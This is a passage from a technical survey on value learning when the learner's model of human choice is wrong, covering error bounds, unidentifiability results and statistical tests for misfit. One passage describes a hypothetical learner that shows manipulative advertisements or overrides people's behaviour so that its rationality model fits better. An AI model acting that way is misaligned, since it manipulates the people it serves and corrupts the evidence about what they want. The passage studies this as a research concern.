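Hong and colleagues proved a pessimistic and an optimistic theorem about small errors in the human model. The pessimistic one applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any human model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two sets of reward parameters is more than half the largest possible value. The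 recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so the error doesn't come from an unlucky sample.

The proof works by adding a narrow spike to the person's action probabilities at exactly the recorded actions. Suppose a person likes low pedal pressures, on a scale from 0 to 1, but has an odd attraction to pressures extremely close to 1. If the only recorded pressure is 1, the learner concludes that the person likes high pressures. The spike can be so narrow that the person almost never chooses a pressure inside it, so their overall behaviour still matches the model even though the learner's only observation comes from the spike.

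The optimistic theorem requires log-concavity. This means that if we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameters, the graph curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Write θ* for the true reward parameters and θ̃ for the inferred ones. Then

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(person, model)].

The left side is the expected squared error over the datasets the person might produce. The right side is the KL divergence between the person and the model, both given the true reward, averaged over the situations the person encounters.

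When data are plentiful, the learner's predictions under the true reward would differ from the person's choices by the KL divergence on the right. Switching to the best-fitting reward can improve the fit by at most that divergence. Because of the curvature, a reward at distance D from the best-fitting one must fit worse by at least c·D²/2, so c·D²/2 cannot exceed the divergence.

For a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and gaps between −2 and 2, c is about 0.105. Suppose a person's true gap is 0.5, so the model predicts that they will pick B 62 percent of the time, but a mild bias makes them pick it 70 percent of the time. The divergence is 0.013, which limits the squared error to at most 0.25. The learner infers a gap of 0.85, so the actual squared error is 0.12.

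Both theorems can hold because the pessimistic one fixes the data and takes the worst case, the person for whom those data are most misleading. The optimistic one fixes the person and averages over the data they would produce, which would almost never include a press inside the spike. Log-concavity also rules out such abrupt spikes.

Log-concavity is plausible in many simple cases. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should not make them switch. But Hong and colleagues also describe a small grid in which going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing the person go up is evidence for both low and high values.

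Hong and colleagues also showed that the KL divergence caused by a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics grows at most in proportion to the error. This result and the optimistic theorem are compatible with Skalse and Abate's results because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best, and log-concavity requires every change in the reward parameters to affect the fit. The cancelling changes in the village example do not affect the fit, so c would be 0 and the bound would be infinite. A reward function with a few parameters that choices can determine is therefore safer than a very flexible one. Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many reward functions fit equally well.

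The bounds are also hard to use numerically. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula for discounting errors allows a divergence of 500, which is too large to be informative. Nobody can calculate the actual divergence without knowing the true reward. A model can fit well at the inferred reward even when that divergence is large, as with the person who reliably picks the drink they like least.

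Hong and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging. They simulated people who were short-sighted or misunderstood the dynamics in grid tasks and a spacecraft-landing game, and found that reward errors were small when the learner's human model diverged only slightly from the simulated behaviour. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The reward error fell as the researchers moved the learner's human model from near-optimal play towards a model trained on these recordings. But each task had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, so the tests did not cover the flexible reward functions for which Skalse and Abate's results are most worrying.

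### Treating bias as noise

In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour, because it became confident in the wrong reward function. The biases included short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control.

In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because they do not look far enough ahead to notice a larger one farther away. A Boltzmann learner assumes that they considered both and concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more.

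When the learner assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, it often did much better than when it assumed Boltzmann choice. Even confusing a low discount factor with a fixed planning horizon, two forms of short-sightedness, was better than ignoring short-sightedness. These are average results in small simulated tasks, so they are compatible with Skalse and Abate's proof that a wrong discount factor can be disastrous in the worst case.

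A correctly modelled bias can even make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever their preferred speed, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake, while the other short-sighted drivers merged. A learner that correctly modelled the short-sightedness could use this difference to infer how much they cared about speed.

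### Wrong menus

A learner can be wrong about which options a person had, as when a shopper buys margarine because the butter has sold out. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) point out in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* that an option can also be missing because the person overlooked it, as when a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack.

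If a person chooses something that was not on the learner's menu, the set of options it assumes the person has, the error is obvious. Freedman and colleagues studied cases where the choice was on both that menu and the person's actual one. In their simulations, a person picked the best route available to them across a grid containing lava. The researchers measured regret, the true reward a learner lost by assuming the wrong menu instead of the right one. In the table, "the best route" means the best one on either menu.

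| Who has the best route on their menu | Learner's menu compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Leaves out some options | 0.04 |
| Both | Adds some options | −0.04 |
| Both | Leaves out some and adds others | −0.001 |
| Learner only | Adds some options | 0.228 |
| Learner only | Leaves out some and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, since the learner often chose an equally good route despite its mistake. The highest mean is imprecise because it comes from 24 cases, one of which had a regret of 24.7.

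If the person would pick the same route from either menu, swapping the two menus turns any loss into an equal gain, which is why the first two rows have equal and opposite values. If the two arrangements are also equally likely, the average regret is exactly zero.

The largest losses occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the learner assumes they had. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumes the person could also have taken several shorter routes with less lava, but leaves out the route they rejected. It therefore infers that the person likes both lava and long routes. When the assumed options include the rejected route, the learner still infers that the person likes long routes but correctly infers that they dislike lava.

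Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers err towards larger menus. This advice rests mostly on menus drawn at random, and a larger menu can still mislead the learner. In a test with a more realistic bias, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the learner's menu also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The learner took the person's long route through lava as a deliberate choice, with a regret of 0.666. Freedman and colleagues also propose that a robot check its menu with the person when a choice looks unrealistic.

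## When observed choices can reveal that the model is wrong

When a person chooses something outside the options the learner assumed they had, the choice immediately reveals an error. Most errors in the human model are harder to detect, because the learner can adjust the reward function to explain what the person did.

Suppose the learner considers a set of reward functions, and its human model f turns each reward function R into choice probabilities f(R). Write π for the person's real choice probabilities. Their choices can reveal an error only if

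π ≠ f(R) for every R in the set.

If even one reward function reproduces the policy π under the learner's human model, the learner can fit the choices perfectly, however wrong that model is. Skalse and Abate's theorems about harmless and harmful errors cover only these cases, where the choices don't reveal the error.

The condition concerns probabilities, so a single choice is rarely enough to show that the model is wrong. The Boltzmann-rational model assigns every option a nonzero probability, so only the frequencies of options over many choices can contradict it.

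### Why an unrestricted Boltzmann model always fits

If a person picks every option on a menu at least occasionally, the Boltzmann model fits their choices exactly when each option's reward is r(c) = ln P(c) / β. Then exp(β·r(c)) equals P(c), and these values already add up to 1, so the formula returns the observed frequencies. For example, if someone picks three snacks 70, 20 and 10 percent of the time, rewards of −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30 fit perfectly with β = 1.

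Skalse and Abate note that the same is true of sequences of actions. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in situation s, and give each action the value Q(s, a) = ln π(a|s) / β. Now define the reward as

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and E averages over what might happen next. Under this reward, the value of taking action a and then acting optimally is exactly Q(s, a), so the model reproduces the person's behaviour.

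*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the corresponding result for maximum causal entropy. We can pick any number as the long-run value of each situation, and some reward function will fit the behaviour perfectly.

This freedom exists because the reward function has more unknowns than the choices can determine. A person who faces ten situations with three actions each has 20 independent choice probabilities, because the three in each situation must add up to 1. An unrestricted reward function has 30 numbers, one for each action in each situation, so ten remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more data from the same environment never removes this freedom. It only makes the estimates of the 20 probabilities more precise.

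Observed choices alone don't identify the discount factor either. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) builds on a 2002 result by Magnac and Thesmar to show that for any discount factor from 0 up to 1, some reward function explains the choices perfectly. A wrong discount factor can lead to very bad decisions, but an unrestricted learner that observes only one environment cannot detect the error.

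The optimality model is just as hard to contradict, because someone who values everything equally cannot make a wrong choice. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies a learner that chooses the environments in which it watches a person. A reward function fits the person's behavior if it satisfies a set of linear constraints, and each new environment adds more. But a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, so the learner can find a contradiction only if its designers rule out complete indifference.

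### One menu or two

When the impatient person can have A today, they pick B 30 percent of the time, and a gap of −0.85 reproduces that frequency exactly. For any other frequency between 0 and 100 percent, a different gap would do the same, so the frequency on one menu can never show that the model is wrong.

When both rewards are a month further away, the person picks B 80 percent of the time. Whether this second frequency tests the model depends on what the learner is allowed to adjust to fit it.

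| What the learner fits | What would contradict it | Does it fit this person? |
|---|---|---|
| One gap, first menu only | Nothing | Yes |
| One gap, both menus | Different frequencies on the two menus | No |
| One gap that shrinks with delay | A different favourite on each menu | No |
| A separate gap for each menu | Nothing | Yes |

The learner fits one gap to two frequencies, which leaves one degree of freedom for testing its model. The model must predict the same frequency on both menus, so the person's choices can show that it is wrong.

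The third learner can't fit the two frequencies perfectly, even though it has two parameters, a gap and a discount factor, because exponential discounting can shrink a gap but not reverse it. Counting parameters is a useful guide, but a model can also fail because its parameters have a limited range.

The fourth learner treats "A is available today" as part of what the person values, and it fits the observed choices perfectly. Testing this learner requires a third menu, with both rewards two months further away. If only immediate availability matters, the person should still pick B from that menu about 80 percent of the time.

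### When the human model is free as well

A designer who doubts the human model could have the learner infer it along with the reward. But if the learner considers every possible planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that no choice can contradict it. The three absurd explanations from the first section all fit, and so does any sensible explanation with the signs of both its planner and its reward reversed. The learner therefore cannot learn anything about the reward, even though it cannot be misspecified.

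Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 on regret, the reward a learner loses by not following the best policy. Whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

To see why, let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose it occurs under reward function R when the learner follows a bad policy instead of a good one. Any other policy loses some amount x under R compared with the good policy. Under −R, where the bad policy is better than the good one, that same policy loses at least M − x compared with the bad policy. Since x and M − x add up to M, the policy must lose at least M/2 under R or −R.

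Suppose tea and coffee can each be worth anything from −1 to 1 to a person. A learner that serves tea could lose 2 compared with serving coffee. If it tosses a coin to choose, its worst expected loss is 1. Observing the person's choices can't lower that loss unless the learner assumes something about the planner.

A Bayesian learner has the same problem. To calculate how probable a behaviour is under a given reward function, it must average over planners, which requires a prior probability for each one. That prior is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

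### Simplicity, known rewards and other evidence

The true account of a person's wants and biases may also be the shortest description of their behaviour. If so, each absurd explanation would be slightly longer than the true one, because it includes a description of the behaviour as a component, and a learner that prefers simple explanations would choose correctly.

Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that the true account is so short. It has to specify the size of every bias in every situation and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that judgements of irrationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, which suggests that behaviour alone doesn't determine what counts as irrational. These arguments are qualitative, and someone may still find a short rule for deriving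 biases from behaviour.

The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. It is only a few symbols longer than the true one, so simplicity is a weak reason to reject it. Two cancelling minus signs in a physical theory don't worry physicists, because they make predictions with the whole theory and the extra signs don't change those predictions. But a value learner takes the reward function out of the explanation and acts on it alone, so a wrong sign would make it pursue the opposite of what the person wants.

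Restricting the reward functions helps only if the designer also restricts the planners, because a planner that ignores its reward fits the choices whichever reward functions remain. Suppose a designer assumes that a person would rather have $20 than $10 on the same day, and that the person makes all their choices in the same way. If the person takes the $20 nine times out of ten, the designer can rule out that they reliably pick what they like least. The assumption that people want more money is normative. It is reasonable, but the designer can't confirm it from the choices alone.

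Some assumptions determine the reward function without making the model testable. Economists often assume the reward of one action in each situation, for example that doing nothing is worth zero. With ten situations and three actions in each, this leaves 20 unknown rewards and 20 independent choice probabilities, so exactly one reward function fits whatever the person does. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model will still fit perfectly, but the estimated rewards will be wrong and the model may mispredict behaviour in new circumstances.

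Knowing the whole reward function is much more useful. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed winning a game was worth 1 and losing it 0. With some further assumptions about the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could work out how players thought serve direction affected their chance of winning.

Evidence about the person's thinking could also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, Bob is playing with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two reward functions are opposites, but they lead to the same call.

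If we could see Alice's reasoning, we could check whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob. But we would have to know what each part of that reasoning referred to, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program whose variables have names. We could also watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's hand, but we could infer what she wants from this only if we assumed that she is reasonably good at getting it.

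People can report their mistakes, as when a smoker says he regrets each cigarette. But a report is also behaviour, and for any set of wants, some planner could produce it. The learner therefore has to assume that, at least in some conditions, people's reports reflect what they want better than their choices do. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes people's accounts of their own values.

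With that assumption, we can use reports to test a model. If the impatient person takes A today by mistake, they should regret it more often than when they choose A a month in advance. If they really value having A immediately, we have no reason to expect that difference.

### Restrictions that produce testable predictions

The two menus tested the learner because it assumed that one value gap applied to both. The same test works with two whole environments. In each environment, a family of reward functions fits the person's choices. If the person wants the same things in both environments, the true reward function must belong to both families. If the families do not overlap, at least one of the learner's assumptions is wrong.

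Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two different discount factors, like the different environments discussed in the first section, can shrink the overlap to a single reward function plus an arbitrary constant. Rolland and colleagues turned these results into a condition that a computer can check from the probabilities of each action's outcomes. They warn that small errors in those probabilities can make the check misleading.

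Rolland and colleagues proved that some preferences stay hidden, however many environments the learner sees, when the environment includes something that changes independently of the person's actions, such as the weather. A person who enjoys sunshine but can't affect it makes the same choices as one who doesn't care about it. Missing this preference matters only if the learner can change something that the person could not.

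Adding one more source of behaviour can greatly affect whether observed choices reveal a wrong model. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) simulated experts who shared a reward function but had different discount factors. For many combinations of assumed discount factors, they checked whether any reward function could reproduce the experts' behaviour exactly.

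With two experts in the simplest task, every combination of assumed discount factors had a reward function that fit, and about 40 percent of these transferred badly to new tasks. In that task and two others, only the true discount factors allowed a perfect fit when there were three experts. Each extra expert adds an equation for every action in every situation, but only one new unknown per situation.

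These simulated experts followed the learner's human model exactly, and the researchers knew their choice probabilities without error. Real people may not share a reward function, so a poor fit to their choices would not show that the discount factors were wrong.

Economists also look for something that affects a person's future but not their present, such as the price a student expects to get for reselling a textbook. Abbring and Daljord show that each assumption that something works this way gives an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor.

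In the simplest case, the discount factor equals the change in the log odds of a choice divided by the change in its expected future value. If the future value rises by 0.4 and the log odds rise by 0.3, the discount factor is 0.75. If the log odds rise by 0.5 instead, the discount factor would have to be 1.25, which the model doesn't allow. More generally, the equation can have several solutions. The equations from two such assumptions must share a solution, and if they don't, the data contradict the model.

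This approach is less suited to the impatient person. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) found that these assumptions are usually enough, in principle, to determine how people who give extra weight to the present discount the future. But the resulting estimates are imprecise, because the assumptions capture reversals of preference poorly. Offering the same two rewards today and a month later tests for a reversal directly.

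Limiting the features has a similar effect to sharing a reward function. Suppose the learner builds every reward from price and delay, and observes choices on 20 menus of two options each. The learner must then fit 20 choice frequencies with only two weights, which leaves 18 degrees of freedom for testing the model. However, a missing feature can cause a poor fit even if the human model is right.

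Even choices from a single menu can reveal that the model is wrong if the learner records their order. Because the Boltzmann model treats choices as independent, the impatient person's 15 choices of B on the first menu should be scattered through the record. If the person instead picked A 35 times and then B 15 times in a row, a gap of −0.85 would still fit the frequency of the choices but could not explain their order. The person might have formed a new habit or learned something about the rewards.

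### Evidence the learner never collects

A deployed learner often decides which choices it will see. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) summarises Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016 for agents in this position. The agent considers several explanations of how its actions lead to outcomes, all of them wrong. It adopts the one that best fits its data and acts optimally given that explanation. In equilibrium, those actions keep producing data for which the same explanation fits best, so the agent has no reason to switch.

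Suppose a savings app has to learn whether the impatient person prefers A or B. It can ask on the day A becomes available, or a month earlier at a small extra cost. The app assumes that a shared delay doesn't affect the answer, so asking early has no expected benefit. It always asks on the day, observes B chosen 30 percent of the time, and infers a gap of −0.85. The fit is perfect and stays perfect however long the app runs, because the app never collects the early answers that would contradict its assumption.

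If early questions were free and the app asked half its questions in advance, the best-fitting gap would be 0.20, and the two observed frequencies would clearly contradict it. A Berk–Nash equilibrium can therefore exist even when the model fits poorly enough for a check to detect. The dangerous cases are those in which the learner's actions also remove the contradiction.

Good results do not rule out a wrong model. He and Libgober show that in some games, agents with a wrong model earn more than agents with a correct one, because their mistaken beliefs change how they play, which changes how their opponents respond.

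A learner can also change the person instead of the menu. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products and concludes that they like what they bought. In the formal version, the learner can either leave a person alone or override their behaviour, making them pursue a new goal with perfect rationality. Everything the person does fits two explanations. The person may have been rational all along and want different things in the new situation, or their wants may never have changed and the learner has overridden their behaviour.

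A learner that gives the first explanation even a small probability may expect to gain from the override if the new goal is easy to satisfy and pursuing it interferes little with what the person originally wanted. After the override, the person behaves exactly as a perfectly rational person would, so a learner that assumes rationality will find that its model of the human fits better than before.

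## Testing the human model on recorded choices

A stored record of choices lets a designer test a human model without asking the person anything new. The designer groups the choices by menu, then works out what the model holds constant from one group to the next. For the impatient person, the designer checks whether one value gap can explain both menus. This check works only if the record shows whether A was available today. Designers should store the full menu, the time, the order of the choices and who made them, even if the learner doesn't use all of it.

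### The likelihood-ratio test

The likelihood-ratio test fits two models to the same choices and compares how probable each makes them. Here, one is the learner's model, with a single gap. The other gives each menu its own gap, so it reproduces the observed counts exactly. The test statistic is

G² = 2 Σ O·ln(O/E),

where O is how often the person chose an option on a menu, E is how often the learner's model predicts they would, and the sum runs over both options on both menus.

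The learner's fitted gap of 0.20 predicts that the person picks B 55 percent of the time. With 50 choices per menu, the expected counts on each menu are 27.5 for B and 22.5 for A. The person actually picked B 15 times when A was available today and 40 times when both rewards were delayed, so

G² = 2·[15·ln(15/27.5) + 35·ln(35/22.5) + 40·ln(40/27.5) + 10·ln(10/22.5)] = 26.5.

Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that if the learner's model is right and the record is long, G² follows a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra parameters in the more flexible model. The flexible model here has one extra gap, so there is one degree of freedom, and a correct learner's model would produce a G² above 3.84 in 5 percent of records. The p-value for 26.5, the probability of a G² at least that large if the model is right, is about 3 in 10 million. For Bradley–Terry models with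 many options, *Wilks' theorems in some exponential random graph models* (2012) compares the statistic with a normal distribution instead.

Exponential discounting does not explain the choices, because it cannot reverse the gap. At best, it predicts an even split on the delayed menu. If each choice were a coin flip, the chance of picking B at least 40 times out of 50 would be about 1 in 84,000.

With only 10 choices per menu in the same proportions, so that the person chooses B 3 times from one menu and 8 times from the other, G² falls to 5.3 and p rises to about 0.02. This p-value is too low, because the chi-squared approximation is poor for such small counts. An exact calculation that holds the total number of B choices at 11 gives p = 0.07. If the designer rejects the model whenever G² exceeds 3.84, a test with 10 choices per menu would reject it for this person only about 65 percent of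 the time.

Detecting milder biases takes far more data. If someone picks B half the time on one menu and 60 percent of the time on the other, the designer needs nearly 400 choices per menu for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Passing a test on a short record is therefore only weak evidence that a human model is correct.

### Comparisons that do not add up

With three or more options, a designer can test the Bradley–Terry model even if each pair appears in only one situation, because the model requires the log odds of choosing A over C to equal the log odds of choosing A over B plus the log odds of choosing B over C.

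Suppose a person chooses between each pair of three snacks 100 times. They pick A over B 70 times, B over C 70 times, and A over C only 55 times. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts about 58, 58 and 67. The model fits two utility gaps to three frequencies, which leaves one degree of freedom to test the fit. The likelihood-ratio statistic G² is 17.0, with a p-value of about 0.00004.

An older test, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published in 1940, looks for violations of transitivity by counting cycles, which are triples of options where a person usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Noise also produces cycles. Someone who decides each comparison by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, so the designer has to compare the count with what the model would produce by chance. The snack example contains no cycle, so this test would miss it.

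Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, propose a test that uses the size of each disagreement. It applies to graded answers, where people report how much better one option is. The designer fits one score μ to each option and calculates

R = Σ n·(ȳ − (μ̂₁ − μ̂₂))²,

where the sum runs over the pairs, n is the number of comparisons of a pair, ȳ is the average answer, and μ̂₁ − μ̂₂ is the difference between the two fitted scores. A large R means that no set of scores explains the answers well.

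In a simulation with 30 options and ten comparisons of every pair, Singh and Davidov confined the inconsistency to two triples. The Kendall–Smith count detected it in 8 percent of datasets, a version of the count adapted to graded answers in 50 percent, and R in 82 percent. R became much weaker when comparisons were spread very unevenly. In one such simulation, where the inconsistent triple was among the frequently compared pairs, R detected it 11 percent of the time. Restricting the sum to the frequently compared pairs raised the detection rate to 68 percent.

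These tests depend on which comparisons the record contains. If people compared only A with B, B with C and C with D, each new option adds one score and one comparison, so the scores fit perfectly and R is zero even if the model is wrong. A designer who plans to test the model later should therefore also collect some comparisons that complete triangles, such as A with C.

Singh and Davidov also tested nine seasons of American professional basketball, treating teams as options and games as comparisons. No season's results fitted a single set of team strengths, but a team in a cycle one season had only about an even chance of being in one the next. A designer who finds a similar misfit in a person's choices should be cautious about attributing it to particular options.

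For yes-or-no choices, they offer a version of R that uses Bradley–Terry predictions instead of score differences. They find it not fully satisfactory because it doesn't properly account for the answers being binary. G² does, as long as each pair has enough comparisons.

A misfit can also come from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve, which turns score gaps into probabilities. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, alternates between fitting the curve and fitting the scores, requiring only that a larger gap never lowers the chance of winning. No such curve can fit the snack example, because the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B, so A should beat C at least 70 percent of the time. If A had beaten C 75 times, a flatter curve could have explained all the results.

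### Adding and removing options

Menus with more than two options let the designer test independence of irrelevant alternatives, the property that fails in the red bus and blue bus example. If the record contains menus with and without the blue bus, the designer can keep only the days when the commuter drove or took the red bus, then use G² to test whether the proportions of those two choices differ between the menus.

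Suppose the commuter drives on 50 of the 100 days before the blue bus is introduced and takes the red bus on the rest. Over the next 100 days, they drive 50 times and take each bus 25 times. Among the days when they either drive or take the red bus, the car's share rises from 50/100 to 50/75, which gives a G² of 4.9 and a p-value of about 0.03. Even for this textbook violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives, 100 choices per menu are barely enough to detect it.

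Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a test in 1984 that does not need a second menu. The designer fits the feature weights to all the choices, then deletes one option along with every choice of it and fits them again. If independence holds, both fits estimate the same weights, and the reduced one is just less precise. For a single weight w, the statistic is

H = (w_reduced − w_full)² / (V_reduced − V_full),

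where V is the estimated variance of each fit. The denominator is a difference because, when the model is right, the full fit is as precise as possible and its error is uncorrelated with the gap between the fits.

Suppose the weight on price is −0.50 (standard error 0.04) in the full data and −0.62 (standard error 0.05) without the blue bus. Then H = 0.12² / (0.05² − 0.04²) = 16. With one degree of freedom, p is about 6 in 100,000, so the similar buses have distorted the inferred weight on price.

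The test needs features, such as price, that vary between occasions. If the learner only gives each option its own reward, deleting one option leaves the ratios of the other options' counts unchanged, so the two fits agree exactly whatever the person does. In small samples the estimated denominator of H can be negative, and H then has no sensible interpretation.

### Errors larger than the model expects

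Halbert White's 1982 information matrix test compares two measures of how much a choice reveals about the weights. The first, J, is the average curvature of the log-likelihood, and the second, Σ, is the variance of its slope from choice to choice. If the model is right, the two are equal.

In *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, Li and Huggins (2022) show that the posterior has the wrong variance when this equality fails. With N choices and a single weight, the posterior's variance is roughly 1/(J·N), while the estimate's real variance from one record to another is Σ/(J²·N). If Σ is larger than J, the learner is overconfident.

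For example, a Bradley–Terry learner might fit a weight w to the price difference x between two products. Its predicted probability that the person picks the cheaper product is q, and y is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. J is then the average of x²·q·(1 − q) over the recorded choices, and Σ is the average of x²·(y − q)². The test therefore checks whether the squared errors are as large as the model predicts, counting choices with larger price differences more heavily.

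Suppose a shopper picks the cheaper product 80 percent of the time when the price difference is $1 and 85 percent of the time when it is $3, perhaps because they sometimes misread the labels. If both differences appear equally often, the best fit is w = 0.71, which predicts 67 and 89 percent. The shopper picks the more expensive product more often than the model predicts when the difference is $3, so Σ is 0.67 while J is 0.54. The learner's posterior variance should be about 24 percent larger.

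The information matrix test cannot detect the impatient person's reversal, because a learner with a single gap predicts 0.55 for every choice. The average squared error is then always 0.55 × 0.45, which is also the curvature, so J and Σ are equal. When features vary, the usual chi-squared cut-off tends to reject correct models too often in small samples, so finding the cut-off by simulation is safer.

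### Predictive checks

Each of these tests looks for one kind of fault. A predictive check lets the designer choose the pattern to look for. The basic procedure, which Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, and Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, both describe, has four steps:

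1. Choose a statistic that would look unusual if the feared error were real. To look for impatience, use the difference between B's share on the delayed menu and its share when A is available today.
2. Draw a value gap from the posterior.
3. Simulate 100 choices with that gap, 50 on each menu, and calculate the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, then find how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

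The choice of statistic matters most. A designer might use the longest run of identical choices to look for habits, or the share of choices in which the person took a clearly worse option to look for careless errors. For the impatient person, three statistics lead to three different conclusions.

| Statistic | Real record | Middle 95% of simulated records |
|---|---|---|
| B's share overall | 55% | 41% to 69% |
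| B's share when both rewards are delayed | 80% | 38% to 72% |
| Difference between the menus | 50 points | −20 to 20 points |

The overall share looks perfect because the learner set its gap to match that share. Moran and colleagues call this using the data twice, because the designer fits the model to the record and then checks whether the same record looks typical of the fitted model.

The paper's main example is a model that assumes bell-shaped data with a known spread, when the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme outliers. When the test statistic is the average, the p-value approaches 0.5 as data accumulate, whether the model is right or wrong, because the fitted mean follows the observed mean.

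B's share on the delayed menu shows a milder form of the problem. Choices from that menu are half the data, so they pull the fitted share from 30 percent to 55, halfway to their own share. The check ignores that pull and gives a p-value of about 0.002. If one gap fit both menus, the delayed share would exceed the overall share by 25 points only about once in 4 million records. For the same reason, a designer who rejects the model when this p-value is below 5 percent would reject a correct model only about 0.2 percent of the time, but would also miss real errors.

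*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that these p-values generally cluster near one half even when the model is true. They don't cluster this way when the statistic is unrelated to the fitted parameters. The difference between the menus nearly meets this condition, because it is almost unrelated to the overall share that determines the gap. As Zafar and Nicholls point out, a p-value very close to 0 or 1 is still a sign of possible misfit. A p-value nearer the middle is much harder to interpret.

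One remedy, proposed in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2006), is to recalibrate the p-value with a second round of simulation. The designer simulates many records from the model before fitting it to any data, runs the whole check on each, and checks how unusual the real p-value is among the resulting p-values. This corrects the false-alarm rate. But Moran and colleagues proved that in the Cauchy example the recalibrated p-value has the same distribution whether the model is right or wrong, so it cannot detect the error.

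### Holding out part of the record

A more direct remedy is to fit the model to one part of the record and run the check on the rest. Moran and colleagues developed this method independently of Li and Huggins, and both groups proved that it gives the correct false-alarm rate for a broad class of statistics, given enough data. In the Cauchy example, the check rejects the wrong model with probability approaching 1, because the new average is far from the old one.

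Held-out checks also expose overfitting. Moran and colleagues fitted 100 weights to 50 observations, varying how strongly the prior restrained the weights. When the prior was too weak, the model fitted the noise in its data. The ordinary check and both recalibrated versions they tried still passed the model, but the held-out check rejected it. A value learner with a flexible reward function and few recorded choices runs a similar risk of overfitting.

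Splitting the record leaves less data for both fitting and checking. If the designer fits the gap to half of the impatient person's choices on each menu and checks the rest, the difference between the menus gives a p-value of about 4 in 10,000. The ordinary check on the full record gives about 5 in 10 million. Choosing a good statistic helped more here than holding out data. The result also depends on which choices the designer holds out, and some statistics, such as the longest run in the whole record, can't be computed after a random split.

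The split should match how the learner will be used. Suppose the designer fits the gap only to choices made when A was available today and holds out the entire delayed menu. The model then predicts that the person will pick B about 30 percent of the time, with 95 percent of simulated shares between 12 and 48 percent. The person actually picks B 80 percent of the time. Holding out a whole menu is a harder test than a random split because the learner has to predict choices in a situation that was not in the data used to fit it.

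Li and Huggins give similar advice for grouped and time-ordered data. When a record covers many people, holding out some of each person's choices tests the model of individual choice, while holding out all of some people's choices tests the assumptions about how people differ. If the learner has to predict far ahead, the designer should fit the model to the early choices and test it on the later ones. For short-term prediction, it may be better to hold out choices from throughout the record.

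A check on a single split can miss a model's errors about the spread of the data. Suppose the model gets the average right but the real variance is five times what it assumes. If the statistic is the average, a check at the 5 percent level detects the problem only about 38 percent of the time, however much data there is. If the real variance is smaller than the model assumes, the check rarely detects the error.

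Li and Huggins therefore propose a divided check for large records. The designer cuts the record into many parts, splits each one, and calculates a p-value for each. If the model is right, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, which a standard test can check. They recommend slightly fewer parts than the square root of the number of choices, so 10,000 choices would make about 91 parts of 110 choices each.

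In simulations where the data's variance was higher or lower than the model assumed, the divided check eventually detected every misfit except the mildest, where the true variance was 90 percent of the assumed one. The ordinary check, with the average as its statistic, detected none. But the divided check needs a lot of data, and a single split is better for short records or large misfits.

### Repeated choices and repeated tests

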